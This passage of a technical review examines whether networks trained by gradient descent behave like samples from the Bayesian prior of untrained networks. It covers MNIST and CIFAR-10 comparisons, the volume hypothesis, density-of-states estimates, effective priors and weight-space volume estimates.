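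*Bounds on learning with power-law priors*, a conference abstract by Ridout, Nemenman and colleagues from the same collaboration, concludes that this is the only type of prior that allows successful learning when a network can express any function on its training data. In his thesis, Mingard sometimes calls a Zipfian prior necessary for good learning, or required for optimal learning in the Bayesian setting he studies, but elsewhere writes that it "may be necessary (but not sufficient)". The cautious version fits the theorems better. The thesis lists the full paper as unpublished, with submission planned for late 2025, and there doesn't seem to be a version on arXiv yet. Until one appears, I would treat the rank law as a well-supported observation about untrained networks, and its necessity for learning as a promising result that still needs outside scrutiny.

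## Testing whether gradient descent follows the prior

Random sampling can train a network without an optimiser. The procedure draws random weights repeatedly and keeps only the networks that label every training example correctly. Each function that fits the training data appears among these networks in proportion to its prior probability, so the procedure samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior $P_B(f \mid S)$ with a 0-1 likelihood. It is too slow for all but the smallest problems. But if gradient descent ends at each function about as often as this procedure would, the optimiser is only a fast way to find weights that fit, and the prior of the untrained network explains how the trained network generalises.

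Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested function by function whether gradient descent follows the prior in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Later researchers have mostly debated a weaker claim, the volume hypothesis, which concerns only how well networks that fit the training data generalise on average.

### A million networks on MNIST

The main test used a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The network classified MNIST digits as even or odd. The researchers fixed 10,000 training images and 100 test images. In each run, they trained the network from random weights with SGD, stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and recorded its labels on the test images. These labels again stand for the function $f$. The researchers did a million runs and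 estimated $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$ as the share of runs that produced the labelling for $f$.

Even a strongly biased network would practically never fit 10,000 images by chance, so Mingard and colleagues could not estimate $P_B$ by guessing weights and used the infinite-width Gaussian process instead. They treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1, calculated the exact posterior under Gaussian noise with a very small variance (0.002), drew a million functions from it and labelled each output by its sign. They therefore substituted an infinitely wide network for the real one, and almost noise-free regression for the 0-1 likelihood.

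There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both distributions. According to Mingard's thesis, one labelling with a single mistake had about half of the probability under each. The two probabilities of a common labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average labelling has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The SGD-trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, slightly more than the 1.61% from sampling the Gaussian process posterior.

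The agreement is worse for rare functions. Functions found in both samples account for 99.96% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 97.70% of SGD's. About one SGD run in 43 ended at a function that a million draws from the Gaussian process never produced, whereas only about one Gaussian process draw in 2,500 produced a function that no SGD run found. Mingard notes that the less probable functions all fall on the same side of the line where the two probabilities are equal, so the distributions can't be identical.

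The match across hundreds of functions mostly shows that SGD and the Gaussian process agree about a small number of difficult images, so the hundreds of matches are not all separate confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that, for both methods, errors on different test images are almost independent, and a few hard images cause most of them. Multiplying the error rates of individual images therefore predicts the probability of a whole labelling quite well. Ten hard images can generate 1,024 labellings, and if SGD and the Gaussian process have similar error rates on each of the ten, they will assign similar probabilities to all 1,024.

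Guessing weights is feasible for Boolean functions of seven bits. The researchers drew $10^{10}$ sets of weights for a network with two hidden layers of 40 units and kept those that fit the target function on 32 of the 128 inputs. The probabilities of the functions these networks computed were correlated with, and similar in size to, those from SGD for all seven targets. With cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability), SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as random sampling did. This is the most literal test of the hypothesis, but all seven targets had to be fairly simple because too few random networks would have fit the data otherwise.

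### Why training might resemble guessing

Gradient descent follows slopes, so it isn't obvious why its results should match those of a procedure that guesses. The two provably match in one special case, linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Mingard and colleagues cite a result by Matthews and colleagues (2017) that if gradient descent starts from Gaussian random weights in this case, its solution is an exact sample from the posterior.

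A model with two weights shows why. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and its only training example is the input (1,0) with target 1. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 1 but leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value, because $w_2$ has no effect on the loss. Conditioning a Gaussian prior on the same example also fixes $w_1$ at 1 and leaves $w_2$ with its original distribution. With more weights and examples, training sets the combinations of weights that the data determine and leaves the others at their starting values.

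Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, so the researchers offer only a heuristic argument for them. $P_B$ depends on the volume of weight space that produces a function, while $P_{SGD}$ depends on the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches that function. A function could have a large volume and a small basin. But if volumes differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and other factors change the size of the basins by only a few, the functions with the largest volumes should usually have the largest basins too.

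If this is right, the match should get worse when the posterior is less concentrated on its best functions. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by randomising 20% of the training labels, and tested on 50 images. SGD got 13.4% of the test images wrong, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. Using less data had a similar effect. With 1,000 clean training images instead of 10,000, functions sampled from the Gaussian process accounted for about 40% of the probability of Adagrad, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. So the hypothesis works best with plenty of clean data, which is also when the predictions of any two good learners could differ least.

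### The neural tangent kernel

A second kernel gives a useful comparison. Write $g(x;\theta)$ for the network's raw output at input $x$, before any threshold. The neural tangent kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta\, g(x;\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(x';\theta),$$

which measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. In the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, this kernel stays constant while the network trains. The network then behaves like a linear model, and training it to minimise squared error is equivalent to regression with this kernel.

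The tangent kernel predicted SGD less well than the untrained prior did, even though it is a theory of gradient descent itself. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples using the tangent kernel, and the functions they found covered 65.8% of SGD's probability and 77.5% of the Gaussian process's. They point to two functions with few errors that SGD finds roughly 5% of the time but that have a probability of at most about one in 100,000 under the tangent kernel. They suspected that the theory's infinitely small learning rate caused the mismatch but had not confirmed this.

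The tangent kernel's average error was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, so all three would look nearly equivalent to anyone who compared only test errors. The result also answers part of the worry about hard images. The tangent kernel was accurate and still failed this test, so the Gaussian process's accuracy of about 98% cannot by itself explain why it passed.

### What the choice of optimiser changes

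The Gaussian process posterior does not model the optimiser, so its prediction is the same for every optimiser. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with four common variants of SGD, using cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images. The average test errors were 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. For all four, the function probabilities correlated strongly with $P_B$. But Adam's distribution was much closer to Adagrad's than to RMSprop's or Adadelta's, which resembled each other.

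Adam's error also depended on batch size, rising from 1.13% at 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14% and made the probabilities of the most common functions very similar to those at batch size 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches generalised better than smaller ones.

The researchers call these effects second-order, and distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. This is a fair distinction. Random guessing gets half the images wrong and all of these networks get fewer than 3% wrong, so the prior may well explain most of the improvement. But switching from Adagrad to RMSprop more than halves the remaining errors, and a prior that doesn't depend on the optimiser can't predict that.

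The results with cross-entropy loss rely on expectation propagation, an approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities, and the researchers multiplied its estimates by a constant to make them comparable with SGD's. The constant was 3.59 for the MNIST network and about 115,000 for a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the ratios between the functions' probabilities, so the correlation is still informative, but the agreement in absolute size for the film reviews is not. A smaller experiment on the reviews avoided the approximation by using squared-error loss. With only 2,200 training runs, the functions found by both methods covered 77.0% of the optimiser's probability and 54.1% of the Gaussian process's.

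### The volume hypothesis

Comparing individual functions requires the same function to turn up many times, which limits the test set to about 100 images. Average accuracy is much easier to compare. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines the volume hypothesis as the claim that weights that generalise well occupy a large volume among those with zero training error. If this is true, a typical random network that fits the training data should generalise about as well as a trained one.

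Other researchers use the name slightly differently. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses it for the claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of neighbourhoods in weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. This version doesn't mention generalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) adds that the hypothesis compares solutions for one dataset and doesn't predict how a solution's absolute volume changes as the dataset grows. The paper describes earlier experiments that compared ordinary solutions with "poisoned" ones, obtained by training on the same data plus extra examples with wrong labels. Volume can explain why ordinary training never finds the poisoned solutions.

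Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a function generalises well depends on the test data, so the weights and training set alone don't determine it. They prefer to say that networks are biased towards simple functions, and that the volume hypothesis follows when the target is simple. This seems better, because if the target were complex, the functions' volumes wouldn't change but most of the functions would generalise badly.

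### Guess and check

The dispute began with *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, in which Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until the network fit a very small training set, a procedure they named Guess and Check. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, report that Chiang and colleagues compared these networks with SGD-trained ones at equal values of a normalised loss and found similar test errors. The loss must be normalised because enlarging the weights of a ReLU network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing any predicted label. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of generalisation and SGD's bias is secondary.

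Peleg and Hein argued that the result came from a poor choice of starting weights. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks each from SGD and random sampling. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, it reached 83.6% test accuracy, and random sampling reached 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Random sampling stayed about the same, as expected for a ReLU network.

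The large starting weights had hampered SGD by producing large outputs, which make the loss tiny once the network labels every training image correctly. The gradients are then tiny too, so training practically stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary further away.

Peleg and Hein also took random networks that already fit the 16 images and trained them with SGD. Test accuracy rose in almost all cases, to about the level of networks trained from an ordinary initialisation. So weights that generalise as well as SGD's occupy a small share of the volume of weights that fit the 16 images. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for training sets of this size.

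They also varied the shape of the network. Making it wider improved SGD but had little effect on the accuracy of random sampling or the probability that a random network fits the data. Making it deeper made random sampling less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least with so few examples.

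The method can't handle much larger training sets. A random function fits $n$ binary labels with probability $2^{-n}$, which for 32 images is about one in four billion. Networks fit the labels of real images with higher probability, but the compute required still grows exponentially with $n$, and the experiments stopped at 32 examples.

### Estimating a density of states

Larger training sets require a way to measure volumes far too small to find by random sampling. *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows one from molecular simulation. Pakman and colleagues report that they used much more data than Peleg and Hein and reached the opposite conclusion. In many of their models, the weights that made up the largest volume at low training loss performed about as well on test data as those found by well-tuned SGD, or better. In one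 example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement, and tested sizes in between. Their networks have binary weights, each either −1 or 1. The smallest has 75,958 weights and therefore $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings. They wanted to know the density of states $g(A,Q)$, a term from physics that here means the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. They estimated it with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through the settings:

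1. Start with the same estimate of $g$ for every pair of accuracies.
2. Flip a few of the current weights (typically three to nine) and measure the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Move to the new weights with probability $\min(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ at the walk's current position by a factor $c$, which starts at about 2.718.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace $c$ with its square root and continue. Stop when $c$ is almost exactly 1.

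If one pair of accuracies has a million times as many settings as another, an ordinary random walk would spend about a million times as long there and might never reach the rarer pair. The rule in step 3 makes moves to pairs with a high estimate of $g$ less likely, so the visits become even only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. To save time, the researchers divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks swap positions. With 300 or 600 training images, a single estimate still took between 11 and 27 days.

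They then looked only at settings with perfect training accuracy and found the test accuracy at which $g$ was highest. Because $g$ falls very steeply on either side of this peak, a random network that fits the data will almost certainly have about that accuracy. For the base model on MNIST with 30 training images, random sampling gives 28.5% and full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, gives 58.7%. With 600 images the figures are 75.0% and 88.5%. The advantage of gradient descent in percentage points was:

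| Dataset and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. The gap shrinks as the amount of data grows, except for the deeper model on MNIST between 300 and 600 images. It doesn't close in any of the six cases. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile the findings of Peleg and Hein with those of Yang and colleagues.

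The trend is less clear if one compares the number of errors instead of the gap in percentage points. With 30 MNIST images, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent for the base model, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the other two MNIST models, but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap in accuracy has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so the narrowing on MNIST may partly reflect an easy task. The Fashion-MNIST results are better evidence for the conclusion.

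The comparison also depends on the quality of the optimiser, as it did for Chiang and colleagues. A weight restricted to −1 or 1 can't move in small steps, so Pakman and colleagues had to train with BinaryConnect, which adapts gradient descent to such networks. Training with small batches often gave worse and more variable results than full-batch training. On MNIST with 600 images, the base model reached 81.7% with small batches, only 6.7 points above random sampling, but the gap may be smaller only because the small-batch training went badly. Pakman and colleagues say that small binary networks differ from ordinary ones and that their experiments aren't meant to model large-scale training. They also used far fewer images than the 10,000 for which Mingard and colleagues found their close match. The gap could plausibly keep shrinking between 600 and 10,000 images, but these experiments don't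 show that it does.

The amount of data can't be the only factor in whether the volume hypothesis holds. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which the learner represents an unknown matrix as a product of several others. They prove that the hypothesis fails when the network is wide enough compared with its depth, and holds when it is deep enough compared with its width.

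Neal's infinite-width argument suggests why width could be harmful here. It implies that the entries of a product of two wide random matrices are Gaussian and nearly independent. Observing some entries then gives almost no information about the rest, so a random solution that fits the observed entries is still close to random on the others. The prior of an infinitely wide network can therefore be excellent for one kind of problem and useless for another.

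### When the hidden layers change

In most networks, the layers before the last act as a feature map, which turns each input into a list of numbers. The last layer takes weighted sums of these numbers. Mingard counts any change in the map during training as feature learning. If the map stays fixed, only the last layer learns, and the network is a linear model with random features. Training it from random last-layer weights then amounts to sampling from the posterior, as in the example with two weights.

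This explains why the match with the Gaussian process was so good, and when to expect it to fail. Mingard says the match requires the weights in every layer except the last to stay close to their starting values, as they do in very wide networks with the standard scaling. The Gaussian process's kernel describes the network's random features at the start of training. If training replaces these with features that suit the task, the kernel no longer describes the network.

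Letting the features change during training can be very useful. Mingard reports an experiment with a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a last layer of adjustable width. With the feature map frozen at its random starting point, the network needed about 1,000 features to fit the training data, and reached about 95% test accuracy. When all layers could learn, 20 features were enough to fit the data, and test accuracy was close to 100% at every width. Feature learning therefore improved test accuracy even when there were enough random features to fit the training data.

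His thesis then repeats the original comparison on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network and its Gaussian process. Their overall accuracies were close, at 85.3% for the network and 83.9% for the Gaussian process. (The thesis prints these figures as errors, but that can't be right for a task with two classes.) The function probabilities correlated much less well than on MNIST. The two methods also made errors on different images. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the test images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained network.

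Two identical distributions would have the same error rate on every image, so these two images are enough to show that the distributions differ. Raising $P_B$ to a power slightly above one can't account for the difference. Mingard uses this adjustment to describe the earlier experiments, where trained networks often favoured the most probable functions somewhat more than $P_B$ does, but it can't turn an image that the Gaussian process usually gets wrong into one that it usually gets right. He concludes that the optimiser learns features the prior doesn't capture, and that $P(f)$ is not sufficient to understand generalisation in such networks.

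However, a mismatch doesn't always mean that a network has learned features. Mingard also tested five-layer tanh networks on MNIST, including chaotic ones with large starting weights. At $\sigma_w = 5$, a function drawn from the Gaussian process misclassified 41.0% of the test images, while the trained network misclassified only 9.8%. But a majority vote over many draws from the same Gaussian process had an error of about 10%, and it agreed with the majority vote of the trained networks on all but one image. Single draws did badly because they varied so much at random, whereas training had found something close to the average of the posterior. So the prior was adequate in this case, but the assumption that training behaves like a random draw was wrong.

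### Harder problems

Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, an unusually easy dataset, so the match may exist only because so few test images are in doubt. Harder problems leave more images in doubt, which makes the full comparison difficult to repeat on them. Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed, so a test that takes a million training runs with 100 images would take about a trillion with 200. A higher error rate also increases the number of samples needed because it spreads the probability over more functions. In the chaotic networks with $\sigma_w$ of 3 or 5, no function appeared twice in 100,000 samples.

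Cruder comparisons can be made at larger scales. Mingard and colleagues cite several studies in which infinite-width Gaussian processes and SGD-trained networks had similar test errors on standard datasets, including CIFAR-10. They also cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who approximated the posterior of finite-width networks by Monte Carlo sampling and found larger differences. This result is part of the evidence for "cold posteriors", which a later section covers. The CIFAR-10 comparison in Mingard's thesis shows that similar test errors can be weak evidence that gradient descent follows the prior.

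Error rates on individual images are a good compromise. Estimating them doesn't require multiple training runs to produce the same function, so a few hundred runs would estimate most of them adequately on a test set of any size. They can also reveal a mismatch that average accuracy hides. The rates agreed well on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, with a network that learned its features. None of the experiments described here involved a transformer or a language model. These models rely heavily on learned features, so the CIFAR-10 result is probably a better guide to them than the MNIST result.

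## Inferring a prior from trained networks

The prior of the untrained network predicted fairly well which MNIST images a trained network would get wrong, but it failed on CIFAR-10. Some other prior might do better there. One way to look for it is to start from the functions that training finds and infer which prior, conditioned on the same data, would have produced them. A prior inferred this way is called an effective prior.

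### The trouble with a single training set

Suppose we train many networks to fit one training set $S$, record how often each function appears, and use these frequencies as the prior. Every recorded function fits $S$, so a 0-1 likelihood assigns each of them 1 and the posterior equals the prior. This "effective prior" matches the frequencies from training exactly, but we learn nothing from the match because the same construction would match any other frequencies equally well.

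Many other priors match these frequencies too. We could halve every function's probability and distribute the other half among functions that contradict $S$, in any proportions. Conditioning on $S$ would then eliminate those functions and restore the original frequencies. One training set therefore doesn't determine the prior probabilities of functions that contradict it, and we need those probabilities to predict what training will do with different labels.

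An effective prior makes a real claim only if the same prior has to serve many training sets.

### Constant odds

Bayes' rule provides a test of that claim. As we saw earlier, a 0-1 likelihood leaves the odds between functions that fit the data unchanged. For two functions $f$ and $g$ that both fit $S$,

$$\frac{P_B(f \mid S)}{P_B(g \mid S)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$, so the odds between two functions must be the same for every training set that both fit. This also holds for softer likelihoods that depend only on the number of training errors, because neither function makes any.

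Suppose training on $S$ finds three functions, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and we then add examples that contradict only $h$.

| Function | Frequency on $S$ | Predicted frequency with the extra data | Observed frequency with the extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| $g$ | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| $h$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The odds of $f$ against $g$ were 2 to 1 on the first training set and 2 to 3 on the larger one, and no fixed prior can give both. Under a fixed prior, the odds must also be consistent across pairs of functions. If one training set gives odds of 2 to 1 for $f$ against $g$, and another gives 2 to 1 for $g$ against $h$, then any set that $f$ and $h$ both fit must give 4 to 1 for $f$ against $h$.

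Observed frequencies vary by chance, so the test needs enough training runs. If the true share of $f$ were 2/3, the share observed in 1,000 runs would usually be within three percentage points of it, so an observed share of 0.4 would rule out 2/3. With 20 runs, the observed share could easily be ten points off, so 0.4 would only suggest that the true share is not 2/3.

The functions also have to cover every input that appears in any of the training sets. Among the four one-bit functions from the first section, "always 0" and "flip the input" both give output 0 on input 1. Their prior probabilities add up to 0.5, so the odds between the two possible outputs on input 1 start at 1 to 1. After the learner sees that input 0 gives output 0, the odds become 2 to 1. The prior hasn't changed, but each output on input 1 comes from two functions, and the new example eliminated one from each pair. Someone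 who recorded only the labels of test images could therefore conclude that no prior fits when one does.

Testing the odds this way takes a lot of computation, because it requires estimating the trained-network distribution for several training sets, and Mingard and colleagues trained between $10^4$ and $10^6$ networks for each estimate. In their own comparison, they avoided the problem of the single training set by instead taking the prior from untrained networks, so the results of training could not influence it.

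### Building an effective prior label by label

Mingard's thesis defines an effective SGD prior, which should give a posterior close to $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$ when combined with a 0-1 likelihood. The ideal effective prior minimizes the KL divergence between that posterior and $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$, averaged over all training sets made by choosing half of a fixed list of images at random and drawing their labels from the untrained network's prior. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

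Finding this ideal prior would take far too much computation, so Mingard builds an approximate one:

1. Put the images in random order and give the first one a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Start from new random weights and train the network until it fits every image labelled so far.
3. Let the trained network label the next image, and add that label to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every image has a label.
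5. Do all of this many times and count how often each complete labelling appears.

The true labels of the images play no part. The method relies on the chain rule of probability,

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_m) = P(y_1)\,P(y_2 \mid y_1) \cdots P(y_m \mid y_1, \dots, y_{m-1}).$$

If training samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior with a 0-1 likelihood, each new label appears with its prior probability conditional on the earlier labels. Multiplying these probabilities gives the prior probability of the whole function. For the one-bit functions, the output on input 0 is 0 with probability 0.6, and given that, the output on input 1 is 0 with probability 2/3. The prior probability of "always 0" is therefore 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

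The procedure returns a distribution even when no fixed prior exists. In another invented example, a network trained on image A with either label gives image B the same label 90% of the time, but when trained on B with either label, it gives A the same label only 50% of the time. Under a fixed prior, these two figures would be equal, because both would be the probability that the labels agree. The procedure starts from A in half of its draws and from B in the other half, so the labels agree in 70% of them. The resulting "prior" therefore predicts 70% agreement whichever image comes first, instead of 90% after training on A and 50% after training on B.

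Detecting this kind of failure requires conditioning the finished prior on various training sets and comparing the results with networks trained on those sets. Mingard's average mismatch would measure this, but he never calculates it, so nobody knows how large the error is. Checking a few training sets should be feasible. A single draw from the prior for 20 images already takes 19 training runs, so a few thousand runs on each set would add little to the total number of runs.

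### Learning rate and loss

Mingard applied the procedure to a small fully connected network, using lists of 20 or 100 MNIST images. With SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the effective prior followed Zipf's law, as untrained priors do, and ranked the functions in much the same order as the untrained prior. We'd expect this if slow training resembles random sampling.

At larger learning rates with both Adam and SGD, probability fell more steeply with rank than under Zipf's law. The rankings for different optimisers and learning rates were highly correlated but not identical. Batch size made very little difference at this scale.

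A steeper effective prior could be a side effect of the loss as well as a sign of a stronger preference for the top-ranked functions. A 0-1 likelihood depends only on the labels, whereas squared error depends on the raw outputs. Suppose that, after conditioning on some data with Gaussian noise, the output at a new image has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which gives it a 69% chance of being positive. If the variances of the prior and the noise are both divided by 100, the mean stays at 0.5 but the standard deviation drops to 0.1, so the output is almost certain to be positive. The prior over labellings is unchanged, because shrinking every output of an untrained network never changes a sign. A 0-1 likelihood can't produce the extra certainty, so an effective prior has to include it.

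Mingard demonstrated this with the infinite-width Gaussian process on MNIST, where he could control the variances. The effective prior followed Zipf's law while the likelihood was weak and the training error high, but became steeper when he strengthened the likelihood beyond the point where training error reached zero. Beyond that point, the predictions kept getting more confident but no more accurate. He calls the extra steepness an artefact of using a likelihood that only counts errors to describe a learner that responds to the loss.

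He suggests that a larger learning rate acts like a sharper likelihood, since it tends to find solutions that separate the classes by a wider margin. But he adds that very large steps may move the weights into regions where the network computes trivial functions, and he leaves the explanation open. Until someone separates these causes, I don't think the exponent of an effective prior reliably measures how strongly a network prefers simple functions.

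### Fitting a kernel to predictions

Counting labellings is only practical for short lists of inputs. Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, give up on the probabilities of individual functions and fit a kernel instead. (A later section covers eliciting priors from language models.) They take a family of networks that share an architecture and training settings, and a family of related datasets. They train a network on part of a dataset, record its predictions at other inputs, and repeat this for many pairs of networks and datasets. They then choose the kernel settings $\theta$ that maximise

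$$\prod_{(r,s)} P_\theta\big(g_r(X_s) \mid X_s\big),$$

where $g_r(X_s)$ are the predictions of trained network $r$ at the inputs $X_s$ from dataset $s$, and $P_\theta$ is their probability density under a Gaussian process with that kernel. The correct answers at those inputs don't enter the fit. One kernel with a handful of settings has to account for all the pairs, so it can't simply copy the predictions from each dataset.

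However, the fitted kernel isn't necessarily the prior that the networks started with. Averaging an exact Bayesian learner's posteriors over datasets drawn from its own prior gives back that prior. If the datasets come from elsewhere, the average also depends on the data. In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained 20 ReLU networks on sums of sine waves and fitted a kernel at several stages of training. Early kernels contained only low frequencies and later ones also contained high frequencies, which matches the known tendency of such networks to learn slow variations before fast ones. But the high frequencies were in the targets, so the late kernels describe the data at least as much as the networks.

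The choice of kernel also limits what the fit can capture. When Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to untrained networks with sine activations, random functions drawn from it were periodic, like those of the networks. For ReLU networks, the samples rose and fell in roughly the right way but lacked the sharp corner, which that type of kernel can't produce.

A better test is whether the kernel predicts what happens when the training data change. A Gaussian process has a formula for its prediction at training point $i$ when that point is left out,

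$$\mu_i = y_i - \frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}},$$

where $y$ are the training targets and $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a kernel to the predictions of ten trained networks and then retrained the networks with individual points removed. For the most influential points, the formula's predictions were consistent with those of the retrained networks. Across all points, those that the Gaussian process found hard to predict from the others also tended to change the network most when removed. The main exceptions were at the left edge of the data, where the Gaussian process overestimated the influence of the points.

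This tests one kernel against new training runs on many training sets. The test is easy, because each new training set differs from the original by a single point.

Li and colleagues also used kernels to predict the generalisation gap, test error minus training error. They fitted one kernel to the training data and another to the network's predictions at validation inputs. Each kernel had a separate lengthscale for every input feature, where a long lengthscale means the outputs hardly vary with that feature. If the two sets of lengthscales differ, the network may be relying on the wrong features. On standard regression datasets, the gap tended to be smaller when the lengthscales were more similar, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.86 for different activation functions and training lengths.

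Those correlations compare networks on different datasets, some of which may be harder than others. Choosing a network for a given problem requires comparing networks on the same dataset. Li and colleagues did this with 32 combinations of activation function, depth, width and learning rate, training 50 networks for each. Closer agreement went with a smaller gap on five of the seven datasets and a larger gap on the other two. They suggest that the kernel may have modelled tanh networks poorly on one of those two. If either direction were equally likely on each dataset, at least five of the seven would show a smaller gap about 23% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The method also ranks networks without predicting the size of the gap, and Li and colleagues tried it only on regression with feed-forward networks.

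### The volume around one trained network

Two training runs of a language model practically never end at exactly the same function, so nobody can count how often training produces each one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* describes how to use a single trained network to estimate the probability that random weights would fall in a region around the trained weights where the network behaves almost identically.

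This probability matters for learning even if we know nothing about the rest of the prior. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, study a Bayesian learner that averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighting them by their posterior probability. They compare its log loss with that of someone who knows the true distribution. Let $w$ be the total prior probability of all settings whose predictions are within a KL divergence of $\epsilon^2$ per example of the truth. The learner's average excess loss over $n$ examples is then at most

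$$\epsilon^2 + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

To prove the bound, we delete every setting outside this region from the average, which can only lower the probability the learner gives to the data. What remains is $w$ times an average over settings that are all close to the truth. If $w$ is $2^{-1000}$, this factor adds at most 1,000 bits to the learner's total loss, which is a tenth of a bit per example after 10,000 examples. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. The bound assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true distribution, and it applies to an average over all networks, while ordinary training returns only one.

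Scherlis and Belrose measure a region of this kind around a trained network instead of around the truth. Their region contains all the weight settings reachable in a straight line from the trained weights while the average KL divergence from the original outputs stays below 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They pick a random direction, search for the distance $r$ at which the divergence reaches this limit, and repeat for many directions. If $n$ is now the number of weights, the region's ordinary volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$. They adapt the calculation to the Gaussian distribution that supplies the starting weights, because some regions have infinite ordinary volume. For instance, if a pixel is blank in every image, changing the weights attached to it never affects the outputs.

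The estimate is correct on average, but almost every single estimate is far too small. For a network with 31 million weights, a direction in which $r$ is 1% longer contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much to the average of $r^n$. Rare long directions therefore contain nearly all the volume, and a sample of a hundred or a thousand directions will miss them. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half of length 1 and half of length 100. Its volume is that of a ball with radius 10, but $r$ is typically about 1.4 in a random direction, so a typical estimate is too small by a factor of about $10^{849}$.

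Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often from directions in which the outputs change slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from quantities the Adam optimiser already records during training. The corrected estimate is still right on average and can't be negative, so it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the true value by a factor of a million. When two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is therefore almost certainly the better one.

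For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. At that probability, describing the network would take about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per weight. This is longer than an ordinary file, which stores each weight in 32 bits or fewer. The true probability may be far higher than the estimate, or training may have moved the weights to values that are very improbable under the starting distribution. If a network like this one generated the data, Feder and colleagues' bound would still allow an excess loss of about one bit per token after 1.2 billion tokens.

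The figure also covers only one region of weight space. Weights far from that region could compute nearly the same function, and the full prior probability would include them. Counting reorderings of the hidden units would change the figure little, since even a layer of 1,024 units has only about $10^{2640}$ orders. The volume that the remaining regions add is unknown.

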